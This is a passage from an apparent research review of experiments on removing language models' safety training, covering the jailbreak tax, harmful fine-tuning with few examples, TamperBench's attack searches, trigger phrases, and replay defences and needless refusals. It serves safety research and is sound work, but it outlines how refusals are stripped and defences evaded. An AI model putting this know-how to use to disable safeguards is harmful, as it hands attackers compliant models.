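The studies of safety data test adding refusals, while *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests removing them. To avoid having to judge harmful answers, the researchers made Llama-3.1 models refuse harmless questions about biology or mathematics, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning. They then tried to get answers with seven kinds of jailbreak prompt and, for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, by retraining on proper questions and answers from the refused subject.

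Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of the model's original accuracy that is missing when it answers again:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{answered}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here A_base is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and A_answered is its later accuracy on the questions it does not refuse. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems. If, after retraining, it answers 950 of 1,000 problems and gets 874 right, its accuracy when answering is 92.0 per cent, and the tax is (93.9 − 92.0)/93.9, or 0.02. Counting the 50 refusals as errors would raise the tax to 0.07, so the formula leaves them out to separate unwillingness from inability. However, it can understate the tax for a model that answers only the easier questions.

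One minus the tax is the helpfulness a model retains on the refused subject itself. Researchers can rarely calculate this for harmful requests, but here the team could test each model before teaching it to refuse. As with other ratios, guessing limits how high the tax can go on multiple-choice tests. The same model's baseline in biology was 79.2 per cent on four-option questions, so random answers, which would score about 25 per cent, would give a tax of only 0.68.

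Some jailbreak prompts reduced the models' accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 per cent, while retraining reduced it far less. When the 70-billion-parameter model refused because of a standing instruction, retraining largely preserved its accuracy in both subjects. Another version had learned to refuse through fine-tuning, which is closer to real safety training. For that version, Nikolić and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the success of retraining shows a loss of accuracy is not inevitable.

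This result is weaker evidence about safety removal than it appears, because the models were retrained on the same subject they were tested on. Training on mathematics problems could improve a model's mathematics, or at least its use of the answer format, and so hide damage done by the retraining. The team checked that models taught to refuse one subject still performed normally in others, but only before the retraining. A fairer test would retrain a model to answer biology questions and then measure its mathematics. A recently taught refusal may also be easier to remove than a developer's safety training, built up over many rounds.

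### Which property each experiment varied

Most of these experiments changed more than one property of the answers at once.

| Comparison | Correctness | Style | Authorship | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, original or own answers | Probably varied | Varied | Varied | Safety |
| Yang, Pang and colleagues, original or rewritten answers | May have varied | Varied | Varied | Safety and helpfulness |
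| Wu and colleagues, reference or own correct solutions | Same | Varied | Varied | Other skills |
| Wu and colleagues, own correct or own wrong solutions | Varied | Similar | Same | Trained skill and other skills |
| Xie and colleagues, supplied or rewritten safety data | Similar | Varied | Varied | Safety and reasoning |
| Fu and colleagues, outside or own safety data | May have varied | Varied | Varied | Safety and reasoning |
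| Nikolić and colleagues, retraining on proper answers | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied | Accuracy in the retrained subject |

Only the comparison of correct and wrong solutions isolates a single property. Whenever the author of the answers changed, their style changed too. The two may be impossible to separate completely, because style is part of what makes an answer typical of a model. A partial test would be to train one copy of a model on its own answers and another on a different model's answers of the same length and format. If the second copy lost no more ability than the first, style would be a better explanation than authorship.

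None of these comparisons varied who wrote the harmful question-answer pairs. Applying the results to safety removal therefore assumes that unfamiliar wording affects a model in much the same way in a harmful answer as in a Python solution or a refusal. This is plausible because the training loss is computed the same way for every token. But fine-tuning on a small set of harmful pairs requires much less training than most of these experiments used, and the gentler runs by Wu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of familiar text may be small in that case.

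## Experiments that mix ordinary or safety data into training

Adding other examples to the harmful question-answer pairs used for safety removal could change how much helpfulness a model keeps, regardless of who wrote the harmful answers. Few experiments have tested this directly. Most of the evidence comes from the opposite problem, in which developers add safety examples to ordinary training data so that a model keeps refusing harmful requests.

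### What added examples can do

Adding examples of ordinary work to training, known as replay, gives ordinary skills some protection against forgetting, and developers already use it. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers further trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia. They mixed in some of Nemotron's original training data, which Nvidia publishes, and new examples that the model wrote itself. They could aim the self-written examples at the skills they most wanted to keep, such as conversation and reasoning.

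Training on ordinary instructions does not preserve a model's refusals, because the data contain few or no refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters became substantially more harmful after one pass through Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, with StrongREJECT scores between 0.20 and 0.30. Models retain more of their refusals if the added data include examples of refusing.

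Adding ordinary examples does not always dilute the harmful ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B to give archaic bird names to a user called Michael. The model then answered Michael's unrelated questions in a nineteenth-century persona 8.1 per cent of the time. When the team added examples in which other users received bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent. The model seems to have learned from the contrast to associate the old-fashioned style with Michael instead of with birds. Adding unrelated instruction data weakened effects of this kind. The experiment is a special case because it depended on a cue that appeared only in the archaic examples, but it shows that testing suspect data alone can underestimate their effect in a mixture.

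### The missing experiment on ordinary data

An experiment would need to vary the share of ordinary data and measure both refusals and general helpfulness to show how such data affect the helpfulness a model loses in safety removal. Alssum, Itani and colleagues came closest in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), where they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems and replaced a growing minority of these with harmful prompt-response pairs. With no harmful pairs, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0 per cent of harmful requests. This rose to 76.7, 83.3 and then 84.8 per cent as harmful pairs replaced more of the problems, while the mathematics score fell from 24.8 to 22.4, 22.0 and 21.4 per cent.

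The falling score is weak evidence about the effect of the harmful pairs. Alssum and colleagues kept the total number of examples constant, so every harmful pair replaced a mathematics problem, and they attribute the decline mainly to the loss of those problems. The test had 500 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way, which is larger than the decline itself. The model was also trained on mathematics, so the score does not show what happened to skills that the training data left out.

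Keeping the number of harmful pairs constant would create a different problem, because adding ordinary examples would lengthen the training. Only a study that used both designs could separate the effect of the mixture from the effect of the amount. *TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, also includes an attack with mostly harmless data, but it tested only one mixture.

### Replaying safety examples during ordinary training

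The main experiments by Alssum and colleagues concern the defensive problem. They first trained Llama-2-7B to be safe with 10,000 examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, judging whether film reviews are positive, or Python programming. Each dataset had a clean version and a poisoned one, in which a minority of the examples were harmful pairs.

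The team compared ordinary fine-tuning with several methods of preserving earlier behaviour. Simple mixing adds safety examples to the training data. Dark experience replay also uses stored safety examples, but trains the model to reproduce the raw output scores it gave before fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting keeps the model's internal activity on the new task close to what it was before fine-tuning, and stores no safety examples. There were only 5 per cent as many safety examples as task examples.

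The table gives the results for the poisoned datasets, always in the order mathematics, film reviews and programming. Needless refusals, also called over-refusal, are refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Task score (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 / 78.3 / 86.9 | 22.4 / 94.5 / 20.1 | 1.3 / 1.0 / 0.9 |
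| Simple mixing | 5.8 / 6.4 / 7.2 | 21.4 / 94.7 / 19.5 | no figures |
| Dark experience replay | 2.3 / 5.9 / 1.7 | 20.8 / 94.3 / 19.5 | 14.4 / 8.9 / 16.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3 | 20.4 / 94.5 / 18.3 | 3.0 / 1.4 / 2.1 |

Mixing a few hundred safety examples into data that contained harmful pairs preserved most refusals and lowered the task score by at most two points. With clean data, dark experience replay kept unsafe answers below 1 per cent on all three tasks, compared with 66.0, 6.2 and 46.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Task scores were 1.0 to 2.8 points lower. On the programming test, the gap was three of the 164 problems.

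Learning without forgetting appears to have the best balance in the table, but when the team increased the share of harmful pairs in the mathematics data, unsafe answers under this method rose from 2.7 to 55.6 per cent. Dark experience replay kept them at 3.5 per cent. The stored examples of refusing seem to matter more as the data contain more examples of complying.

The number of stored examples mattered less. In the mathematics experiment, cutting it from 250 to 50 raised unsafe answers from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent and left the task score about the same. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Bianchi and colleagues. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises their finding that when refusals make up about 5 per cent of the training data, a model often responds safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts, typically with no loss of general ability.

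Alssum and colleagues repeated only the mathematics experiment on other models. With dark experience replay, unsafe answers fell from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent in Google's Gemma-2B. Mistral's mathematics score was 1.6 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma's was 2.2 points higher.

### Safety examples that the model generates

Alssum and colleagues could replay the original safety data because they had done the safety training themselves. Fang and colleagues studied the more common case, where those data are unavailable. They had each model write requests on sensitive subjects and answer them, then replaced its unsafe answers with refusals. They added these examples to the training data for five tasks: two in mathematics and one each in sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. They repeated each run three times.

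For comparison, they tried the same number of examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, after removing any with answers labelled unsafe. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers on four safety tests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With self-generated safety data | With BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 31.6 |
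| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 43.4 |

The method made all four models safer than they were before fine-tuning. For Llama-3, most of the benefit came from teaching it to refuse requests it had previously answered. When Fang and colleagues replayed its own answers without correcting them, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers 5.9 per cent of the time, hardly better than with no safety data. Leaving out the unsafe examples reduced this to 5.0 per cent, and replacing them with refusals reduced it to 0.6 per cent.

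Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. The largest exception was Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 82.4 to 73.1 per cent on pronoun resolution and from 56.9 to 52.7 per cent on the medical questions. These scores had standard deviations of 8.5 and 3.8 points between runs, so three runs are too few to establish how large the loss is.

Fang and colleagues did not measure needless refusals, so it is unclear whether the models became better at recognising harmful requests or just more cautious. More safety data did not always make the models safer. On one difficult safety test, tripling the share of safety examples raised the proportion of unsafe answers from Llama-3 after mathematics training from 0.9 to 8.1 per cent. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples add noise.

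### Which safety examples preserve refusals

BeaverTails probably made the models less safe because its "safe" label covers not only refusals but also harmless answers to dubious requests. Training on many such answers may teach a model to go along with requests of that kind.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide evidence for this explanation. They sorted safety examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then trained Llama-2-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca plus 50 safety examples, testing one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests protected the model best. In a separate test with BeaverTails, refusals also worked better than a random selection of answers labelled safe.

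Spreading the refusals across different kinds of harm helped further. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), the model averaged 2.37 with no safety data, 1.48 with 150 randomly chosen safety examples, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly across the categories. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 and 0.53, so the selection method made little difference at that size. The paper's abstract attributes a 41 per cent reduction to 0.05 per cent additional data, but the matching result used 100 examples, or 0.5 per cent.

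Pham and colleagues report that helpfulness, as scored by a reward model on ordinary instructions, was stable across the four types. This is a weak test, because 50 examples among 20,000 are unlikely to change general quality much. As the team added more safety examples, needless refusals increased and the gains in safety became smaller.

In *DataRx* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that the most useful refusals are those the model would not have given itself. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and compared several ways of choosing a small number of safety examples. Random examples from BeaverTails again made the model less safe, raising Llama-3-8B's average rate of unsafe answers from 20.2 to 59.2 per cent. Choosing examples whose supplied answer was much closer to a refusal than the model's own answer lowered the rate to 13.7 per cent. With Aegis, another public safety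 dataset, even random examples lowered it to 7.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding safety data changed task accuracy by about 2 per cent or less in most cases. Mistral's score on school mathematics is a possible exception. It was 54.4 per cent without safety data and ranged from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent across the 14 selections of safety data. But all 14 comparisons use the same score without safety data, so one unusually good run could explain why the other scores are all lower.

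### The cost in needless refusals

Task scores can fail to show the main drawback of adding safety data, which is that the model may refuse harmless requests. A model may solve as many mathematics problems as before but refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, models trained with dark experience replay refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with about 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of this difference may be caution that the models had before fine-tuning, since ordinary fine-tuning removes needless refusals along with justified ones.

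In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. They added the same 500 safety examples at each stage. In some runs, the model learned to imitate the supplied answers, while in others it learned to match the original model's output scores, as in dark experience replay.

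Training Mistral to imitate the supplied answers lowered its rate of harmful answers by an average of 51.1 points from the original model's, but raised its refusals of difficult harmless requests by 53.4 points. Matching the original outputs lowered harmful answers by 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by 5.1. Llama showed the same contrast. Preserving a model's existing refusals therefore seems to have little effect on its helpfulness, while teaching it many new ones can make it much less helpful. Combining the two methods left task scores about the same, even though the models refused more harmless requests.

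Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of each of 47 refusals by Tiny Aya Global to the model's harmless training data. In two runs, an automatic classifier flagged 6.2 per cent of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, compared with 5.2 per cent originally and 15.5 and 18.9 per cent after training without the refusals. Needless refusals in English rose to about 15 per cent, from 9.6 per cent originally and 6.0 per cent after training without the refusals. The general quality of the model's answers fell by about as much with the added refusals as without them.

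The wording of the safety examples accounts for part of the rise in needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock statement that opens many refusals from the explanation that follows it. Models trained on both learned to rely on superficial cues in a request. Training on the explanations alone reduced needless refusals and rarely compromised safety.

Adding harmless requests that resemble attacks, paired with helpful answers, to the training data also reduces unnecessary refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 74 to 84 per cent of harmless requests written in the style of an attack. When the training data included an equal number of harmless prompts, the model refused 30 to 51 per cent, but the success rate of attacks on one safety test rose by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

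### From preserving refusals to removing them

Someone who deliberately removes a model's safety training has no reason to add refusals, so the low rates of unsafe answers in these studies do not predict how the resulting model would behave. The principle of replay is more likely to carry over. If training on refusals helps a model keep refusing, then including ordinary tasks should help it keep its ordinary skills while the harmful pairs remove the refusals.

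Mixing in extra data may protect refusals more easily than helpfulness. Refusals are short and similar to one another, so a few hundred examples can preserve most of them. Helpfulness covers many skills, such as writing, arithmetic and translation, and a small set of examples will leave most of them out. The answers in those examples also have to suit the model, since Tiny Aya Global became worse at ordinary instructions even when it was trained only on those.

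Alssum and colleagues' results with poisoned data and no defence are the most relevant to deliberate removal. Most of the training examples were ordinary, but they did not dilute the harmful ones enough to keep the models safe, and the models gave unsafe answers to between 77 and 87 per cent of harmful requests. With the film-review data, the clean version led to unsafe answers 6.2 per cent of the time and the poisoned version 78.3 per cent.

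Training on the poisoned data instead of the clean data lowered the task score by 2.4 points in mathematics, 0.9 in film reviews and 0.6 (a single problem) in programming. A model can therefore lose most of its refusals and still learn a new task about as well. But these scores measure only the task in the training data, so they don't show how well the model kept its other abilities, or whether it would have lost more of them without the ordinary examples.

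A test that trains only on harmful pairs does nothing to protect ordinary skills, so it may overstate how much helpfulness a model loses when its safety training is removed. The size of the error is unknown, but the refusal-ablation results of Dombrowski and colleagues show that a much smaller loss is possible. A large loss after training on harmful pairs alone is therefore a measurement of one method, and some attackers may avoid it by using another.

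## Experiments that vary the amount of data and training

The ability a model loses may depend on the amount of safety-removal training, measured in examples and passes through them, as well as on what the examples contain. If refusals disappear before ability starts to fall, an attacker who stops training in between gets a compliant model that works as well as the original. If both decline from the first few updates, removing refusals always reduces ability. Most studies measured refusals at several amounts of training but ability at only one, which makes it hard to tell these two cases apart.

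### How few examples remove refusals

Two studies from 2023 trained copies of the same model on different numbers of harmful pairs. Yang and colleagues, who introduced shadow alignment, used Llama-2-13B-Chat. Qi and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and made five passes through the data each time.

| Harmful pairs | Llama-2-13B-Chat, violation rate (%) | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate (%) |
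|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | no run | 50.0 | 88.8 |
| 50 | 93.0 | 80.3 | 87.0 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 80.0 | 91.8 |
| 500 | 100.0 | no run | no run |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | no run | no run |

The violation rate counts every answer that is not a refusal, while the harmfulness rate counts only full compliance, so the levels in the first column are not comparable with the others. All three models had lost most of their refusals by 50 examples, and more data made little difference. Of 330 requests, Llama-2-7b-Chat fully complied with one fewer after 100 examples than after 50. The larger Llama's rise from 93.0 to 99.5 per cent is about 13 of 200 questions. Part of that rise may come from better data, because Yang and colleagues checked and corrected only the 100-pair set by hand.

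The ten-example run on Llama-2-7b-Chat had only five weight updates. Runs with more examples also had more updates, so it is unclear from these runs whether the rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent because the examples were more varied or because training was longer.

Internal measurements suggest that the early loss of refusals is a specific change rather than general damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the internal activity associated with refusal while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on ten harmful examples. The activity weakened steadily, and the paper concludes that ordinary catastrophic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of safety.

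*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models trained on harmless data, using a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. When applied to activity at the end of the request, a probe fitted to the original model still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in models that now complied with most harmful requests. The separation shrank at the last position before the reply, more so in models that had lost more refusals. These models could apparently still recognise a harmful request but no longer acted on that recognition. This fits the hypothesis, drawn from the 2026 experiments of Luo, Lee and colleagues in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, that habits change before abilities do. But the result covers only the ability to recognise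 harm, not other abilities such as arithmetic or writing.

### What happened to ability

Yang and colleagues also tested their series on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The score fell as the number of harmful pairs grew, although they consider the drop at 100 pairs insignificant. TruthfulQA is an odd choice for measuring helpfulness, because a model that has learned to imitate a less careful author may repeat more falsehoods without becoming worse at mathematics or summarising. Yang and colleagues ran the six broader tests, which showed almost no average loss, only on the 100-pair versions, so the effect of 2,000 pairs on those tests is unknown. Qi and colleagues likewise ran MT-Bench on only one version for each kind of data.

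Once a model refuses almost nothing, even a slight loss of ability outweighs what an attacker gains by training it on more data. Increasing the number of training pairs from 100 to 2,000 raised the violation rate by half a percentage point. If effective dangerous capability is compliance multiplied by accuracy, as Dombrowski and colleagues propose, a relative fall in accuracy of just over 0.5 per cent would cancel that gain. An assessor who uses a very large amount of data to be thorough may therefore underestimate what the model could do.

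Some helpfulness may be lost even with the smallest amounts of training data. Dombrowski and colleagues found that training on about 50 examples, harmful or benign, lowered the ratings of written answers by an average of 12 to 13 points, while multiple-choice scores in biology mostly held steady. Refusals seem to disappear well before ability does on the biology test, but there is no sign of such a gap on the writing test.

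Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, followed forgetting over the course of training on harmless text. Llama-2-7B-Chat trained either on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions answered by OpenAI models, or on 100 news articles newer than the model. Forgetting was the mismatch between the altered model's predictions and the original's on encyclopaedia articles. It followed the curve

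$$F(P,N)=s-c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

Here N is the number of weight updates, P is the number of weights being trained, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. As N grows, the term b/N shrinks and forgetting rises towards a ceiling. The curve has no flat stretch at the start, so it seems that even a few updates cause some forgetting.

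However, the fit leaves out the first 50 updates, and other experiments suggest that refusals disappear within that range. In the study by Qi, Panda and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 87.9 per cent of test requests after six updates. Kalajdzievski also concludes that stopping early cannot prevent forgetting, but this applies when the model must reach a certain level on a new task. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the training loss fell, so a model should forget little if it has little to learn.

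Training on the news articles reduced the model's ability more than training on OpenOrca did, but it removed fewer refusals. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 24 after the news articles and 16 after OpenOrca. On a set of hard science questions, the news articles lowered accuracy substantially, while OpenOrca lowered it only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent. This is evidence that models need not lose refusals and ability in a fixed order, though 50 requests is a small sample. The original model's 32 refusals are also suspiciously low, since Qi and colleagues found that it complied with none of 520 requests from the same public benchmark.

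Although the score dropped only slightly after training on OpenOrca, the altered model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2 per cent of the science questions. It got some questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and others right that the original had missed. A model can therefore forget a considerable amount while its score stays stable, especially if it was not very accurate to begin with.

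### When more training makes a model less harmful

With harmful pairs, Qi and colleagues found that the number of passes made little difference. With identity-shifting data, Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate was 54.2 per cent after three passes, 72.1 after five and 68.2 after ten. With Alpaca, the rate was lower after five passes than after one. In GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 31.8 per cent after one pass, 27.3 after three and 23.0 after five, and in Llama-2 it was 16.1, 16.7 and 13.0.

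Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting, in which a model copies its training examples too closely, made the models worse at answering harmful requests too. Their search for refusal phrases partly supports this. Between three and five passes, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers without such phrases barely changed (37.9 to 37.3 per cent), while full compliance fell by more than four points. That would happen if the model refused as often as before but gave poorer answers. Between one and three passes, however, the share without refusal phrases fell from 44.6 to 37.9 per cent, so some of the overall decline seems to come from additional refusals.

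*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that with more passes through a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, the model reproduced the training answers more exactly but became much worse at following other instructions. The paper tested helpfulness with only 20 instructions, so it is a poor guide to how much helpfulness a model loses.

The form of the data can change the effect of extra passes. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) trained models on several versions of questions about physical common sense. With the plain version and an obedient-agent version, more passes generally improved accuracy and left harmfulness about the same. With two versions rewritten to resemble instructions, both accuracy and harmfulness fell significantly.

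A larger dataset can also be less harmful than a smaller one. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selected unusual harmless examples from Dolly. Harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then gradually declined. The paper attributes the decline to larger selections containing more material unrelated to harmfulness. If so, harmfulness fell because the content of the data changed, not because there was more of it.

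### A search for the worst case with a limit on lost ability

*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, measures both effects across many amounts of data and training. It covers 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences against tampering. The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Six used harmful training data, two used harmless passages from books, and one altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

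For each pair of model and training type, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings to find the highest StrongREJECT score. The team kept the most harmful run among those that lost no more than a tenth of the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy. Searching settings for the method that altered the prompt's representation would have taken too much compute, so the team ran it with one fixed configuration.

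All 21 models exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT within this limit, and every undefended model with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached at least 0.86. For each of these models, some form of tampering therefore produces a high level of compliance while preserving at least nine tenths of the MMLU-Pro score. A model could still suffer a real loss within the limit, such as a fall from 50 to 45 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

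Small amounts of data also worked on larger models. In preliminary runs with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. Hossain and colleagues give no ability scores for these runs.

A separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used either 64 or 3,000 harmful examples, with 70 trials for each amount. With nearly fifty times as much data, the best StrongREJECT scores rose modestly, from about 0.63 to about 0.70, at similar levels of ability. The researchers warn that the larger set may also reduce ability. The higher scores could reflect better answers as well as fewer refusals, because both raise the StrongREJECT score.

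### Harmfulness without the limit

Raising the permitted loss from a tenth to a fifth made the selected models more harmful, most noticeably Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit on the loss, Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro after harmful training of all its weights.

Such a damaged model can get a high harmfulness score because StrongREJECT's marker grades whether an answer is specific and convincing, but does not test whether the instructions would work. A model can write detailed, confident instructions that are wrong. Hossain and colleagues argue that such models look dangerous by the usual measures but may be unable to give an attacker much practical help, and they introduced the limit mainly for that reason. They inferred this from a general test and did not ask experts to check the damaged models' harmful answers.

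Missing answer letters probably do not explain the collapse. When the team marked MMLU-Pro again with a more lenient language model, the two methods agreed 98.4 per cent of the time, and the only important change affected one of the defended models. But a model's score could still fall because it has stopped answering questions properly, even if it has kept the knowledge. Hossain and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails as a check on one of the defences. With worked examples in the prompt, the model repeated the answer to one of them and ignored the question asked. Without them, it scored 3 per cent, well below guessing. Ordinary and safety data can evidently cause a collapse too, if the training is severe enough.

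In the benchmark comparison described earlier, the changes in MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of −0.39, so a greater increase in harmfulness was loosely associated with a greater loss of ability.

The tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and harder coding usually fell along with MMLU-Pro, but three others were less sensitive:

- Scores on a set of simple Python problems fell by smaller amounts.
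- So did scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.
- LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, had no correlation with MMLU-Pro.

The WMDP result is a reason to interpret other studies cautiously. If tampering barely changes a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge but makes the model worse at mathematics and conversation, a stable score on that test is poor evidence that the model is still as useful to an attacker.

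### Comparing types of data

The six kinds of harmful training in *TamperBench* each used 1,350 examples from the same collection of harmful pairs. They differed in language, in any standard wording added to the pairs, and in whether training changed all the model's weights or only a small added set. The scores are averages over the 21 models, within the limit on lost ability.

| Training data | Average StrongREJECT score |
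|---|---|
| Harmful pairs, with wording that sets helpfulness against refusal | 0.84 |
| Harmful pairs, all weights trained | 0.82 |
| Harmful pairs, small set of added weights trained | 0.81 |
| Harmful pairs, with a fixed trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Harmful pairs translated into French | 0.76 |
| Harmful pairs, with neutral added wording | 0.76 |

The first type had the highest score in 14 of the 21 models, but the range is only 0.08. The choice of grader can change scores by a similar amount. Averaged over the malicious methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with the main grader and 0.76 with another that the team ran locally.

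Training on harmless passages from books had a much weaker effect, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaging 0.35. Hossain and colleagues report that the models lost very little ability from this training. However, book passages are quite different from the everyday instructions in Alpaca and Dolly, so the result does not show how much harm ordinary instruction data would do under the same search.

The ranking also does not show which type of data damages helpfulness most. Hossain and colleagues fixed the maximum loss and compared harmfulness. To compare retained helpfulness, a study would have to select runs that removed the same share of refusals and measure how much ability each lost.

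### Low doses and defences

Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, with shorter training and only 2 per cent harmful data, or about 27 examples if the total stayed at 1,350. At its strongest, this weaker attack brought the StrongREJECT scores of undefended Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B to 0.56, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.39. The full-strength attack brought even defended versions of these models to at least 0.82.

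Training for less time and with a smaller share of harmful data leaves a model considerably less harmful, but the test changed both together, so it cannot show which mattered more. The figure for the base version of Llama is also hard to interpret because that model had no safety training to remove.

The defences withstood only the weak, low-dose attack. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and the Llama base model's from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of another defence, TAR, cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Neither defence made much difference against the full-strength attack. Defences can also reduce a model's ability before any attack. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 14 percentage points with default settings and by 8 after tuning.

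Another defence tries to make a model lose its general ability when someone removes its refusals. *SDD* (2025), short for Self-Degraded Defense, trains a model to respond to harmful requests with well-written but irrelevant text. Harmful fine-tuning then has to make that text less probable, which the paper argues will also make good answers to ordinary requests less probable. In a protected version of Llama-2-7b-chat, harmful fine-tuning lowered MMLU accuracy from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent, about four points above guessing, while harmless fine-tuning of the same protected model raised it to 49.1 per cent.

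*SDD* reports no MMLU score for an unprotected model after the same harmful training, so some of the collapse may come from the amount of harmful training rather than the defence. The published defence had little effect in tests by Hossain and colleagues, so they strengthened its training and then reproduced some of its protection with fixed amounts of harmful training. But when they searched over the attacker's settings, the average harmfulness of two protected models was within 0.04 of the unprotected versions, while the protected models lost no more than a tenth of their MMLU-Pro accuracy. A collapse under one set of training conditions therefore does not guarantee a collapse under others.

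### Best runs and typical runs

The main *TamperBench* scores come from the best of up to 40 attempts. This suits a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, because only one attacker has to find a good configuration and can then share the result. But the scores overstate what an attacker would usually get from a single attempt. They also give little information about what happens when a company fine-tunes a model once for a harmless purpose, since the search selected the settings that did the most damage to safety.

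Choosing the best run also favours runs that scored well by chance. Suppose a run has truly lost 6.5 points of MMLU-Pro accuracy, the limit is 4.5, and the measured loss has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible for a test of 560 questions. The run will pass about one time in six. If ten of the 40 runs were like this, the chance that at least one would pass is over 80 per cent. Some of the selected models may therefore have lost more ability than the limit allows.

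The design could also err in the opposite direction. The search optimized only for harmfulness and applied the limit afterwards, so it may have used many of its attempts on runs that would fail the limit. A search that also rewarded retained ability might find models that are just as compliant and less damaged.

The scores also don't measure how much training each model needed, because the search varied both the length of training and the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. A short run with large updates can change a model more than a long run with small ones. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate after one pass through Alpaca ranged from 15.8 to 46.4 per cent, depending on the learning rate and the number of examples per update.

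To separate these factors, a team could fix the settings, save copies of a model at many points during one run, and test each copy for refusals and ordinary ability. It could then repeat the run with different learning rates. Plotting the loss of refusals against the loss of ability would show whether refusals disappear first, and the team wouldn't have to decide whether to measure the amount of training in examples, passes or updates.

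## Studies of encoded training data

Researchers have removed a model's safety training by using a provider's fine-tuning service to train it on encoded harmful content. Most later work concerns detection, and few papers measure how much ability the altered models lose.

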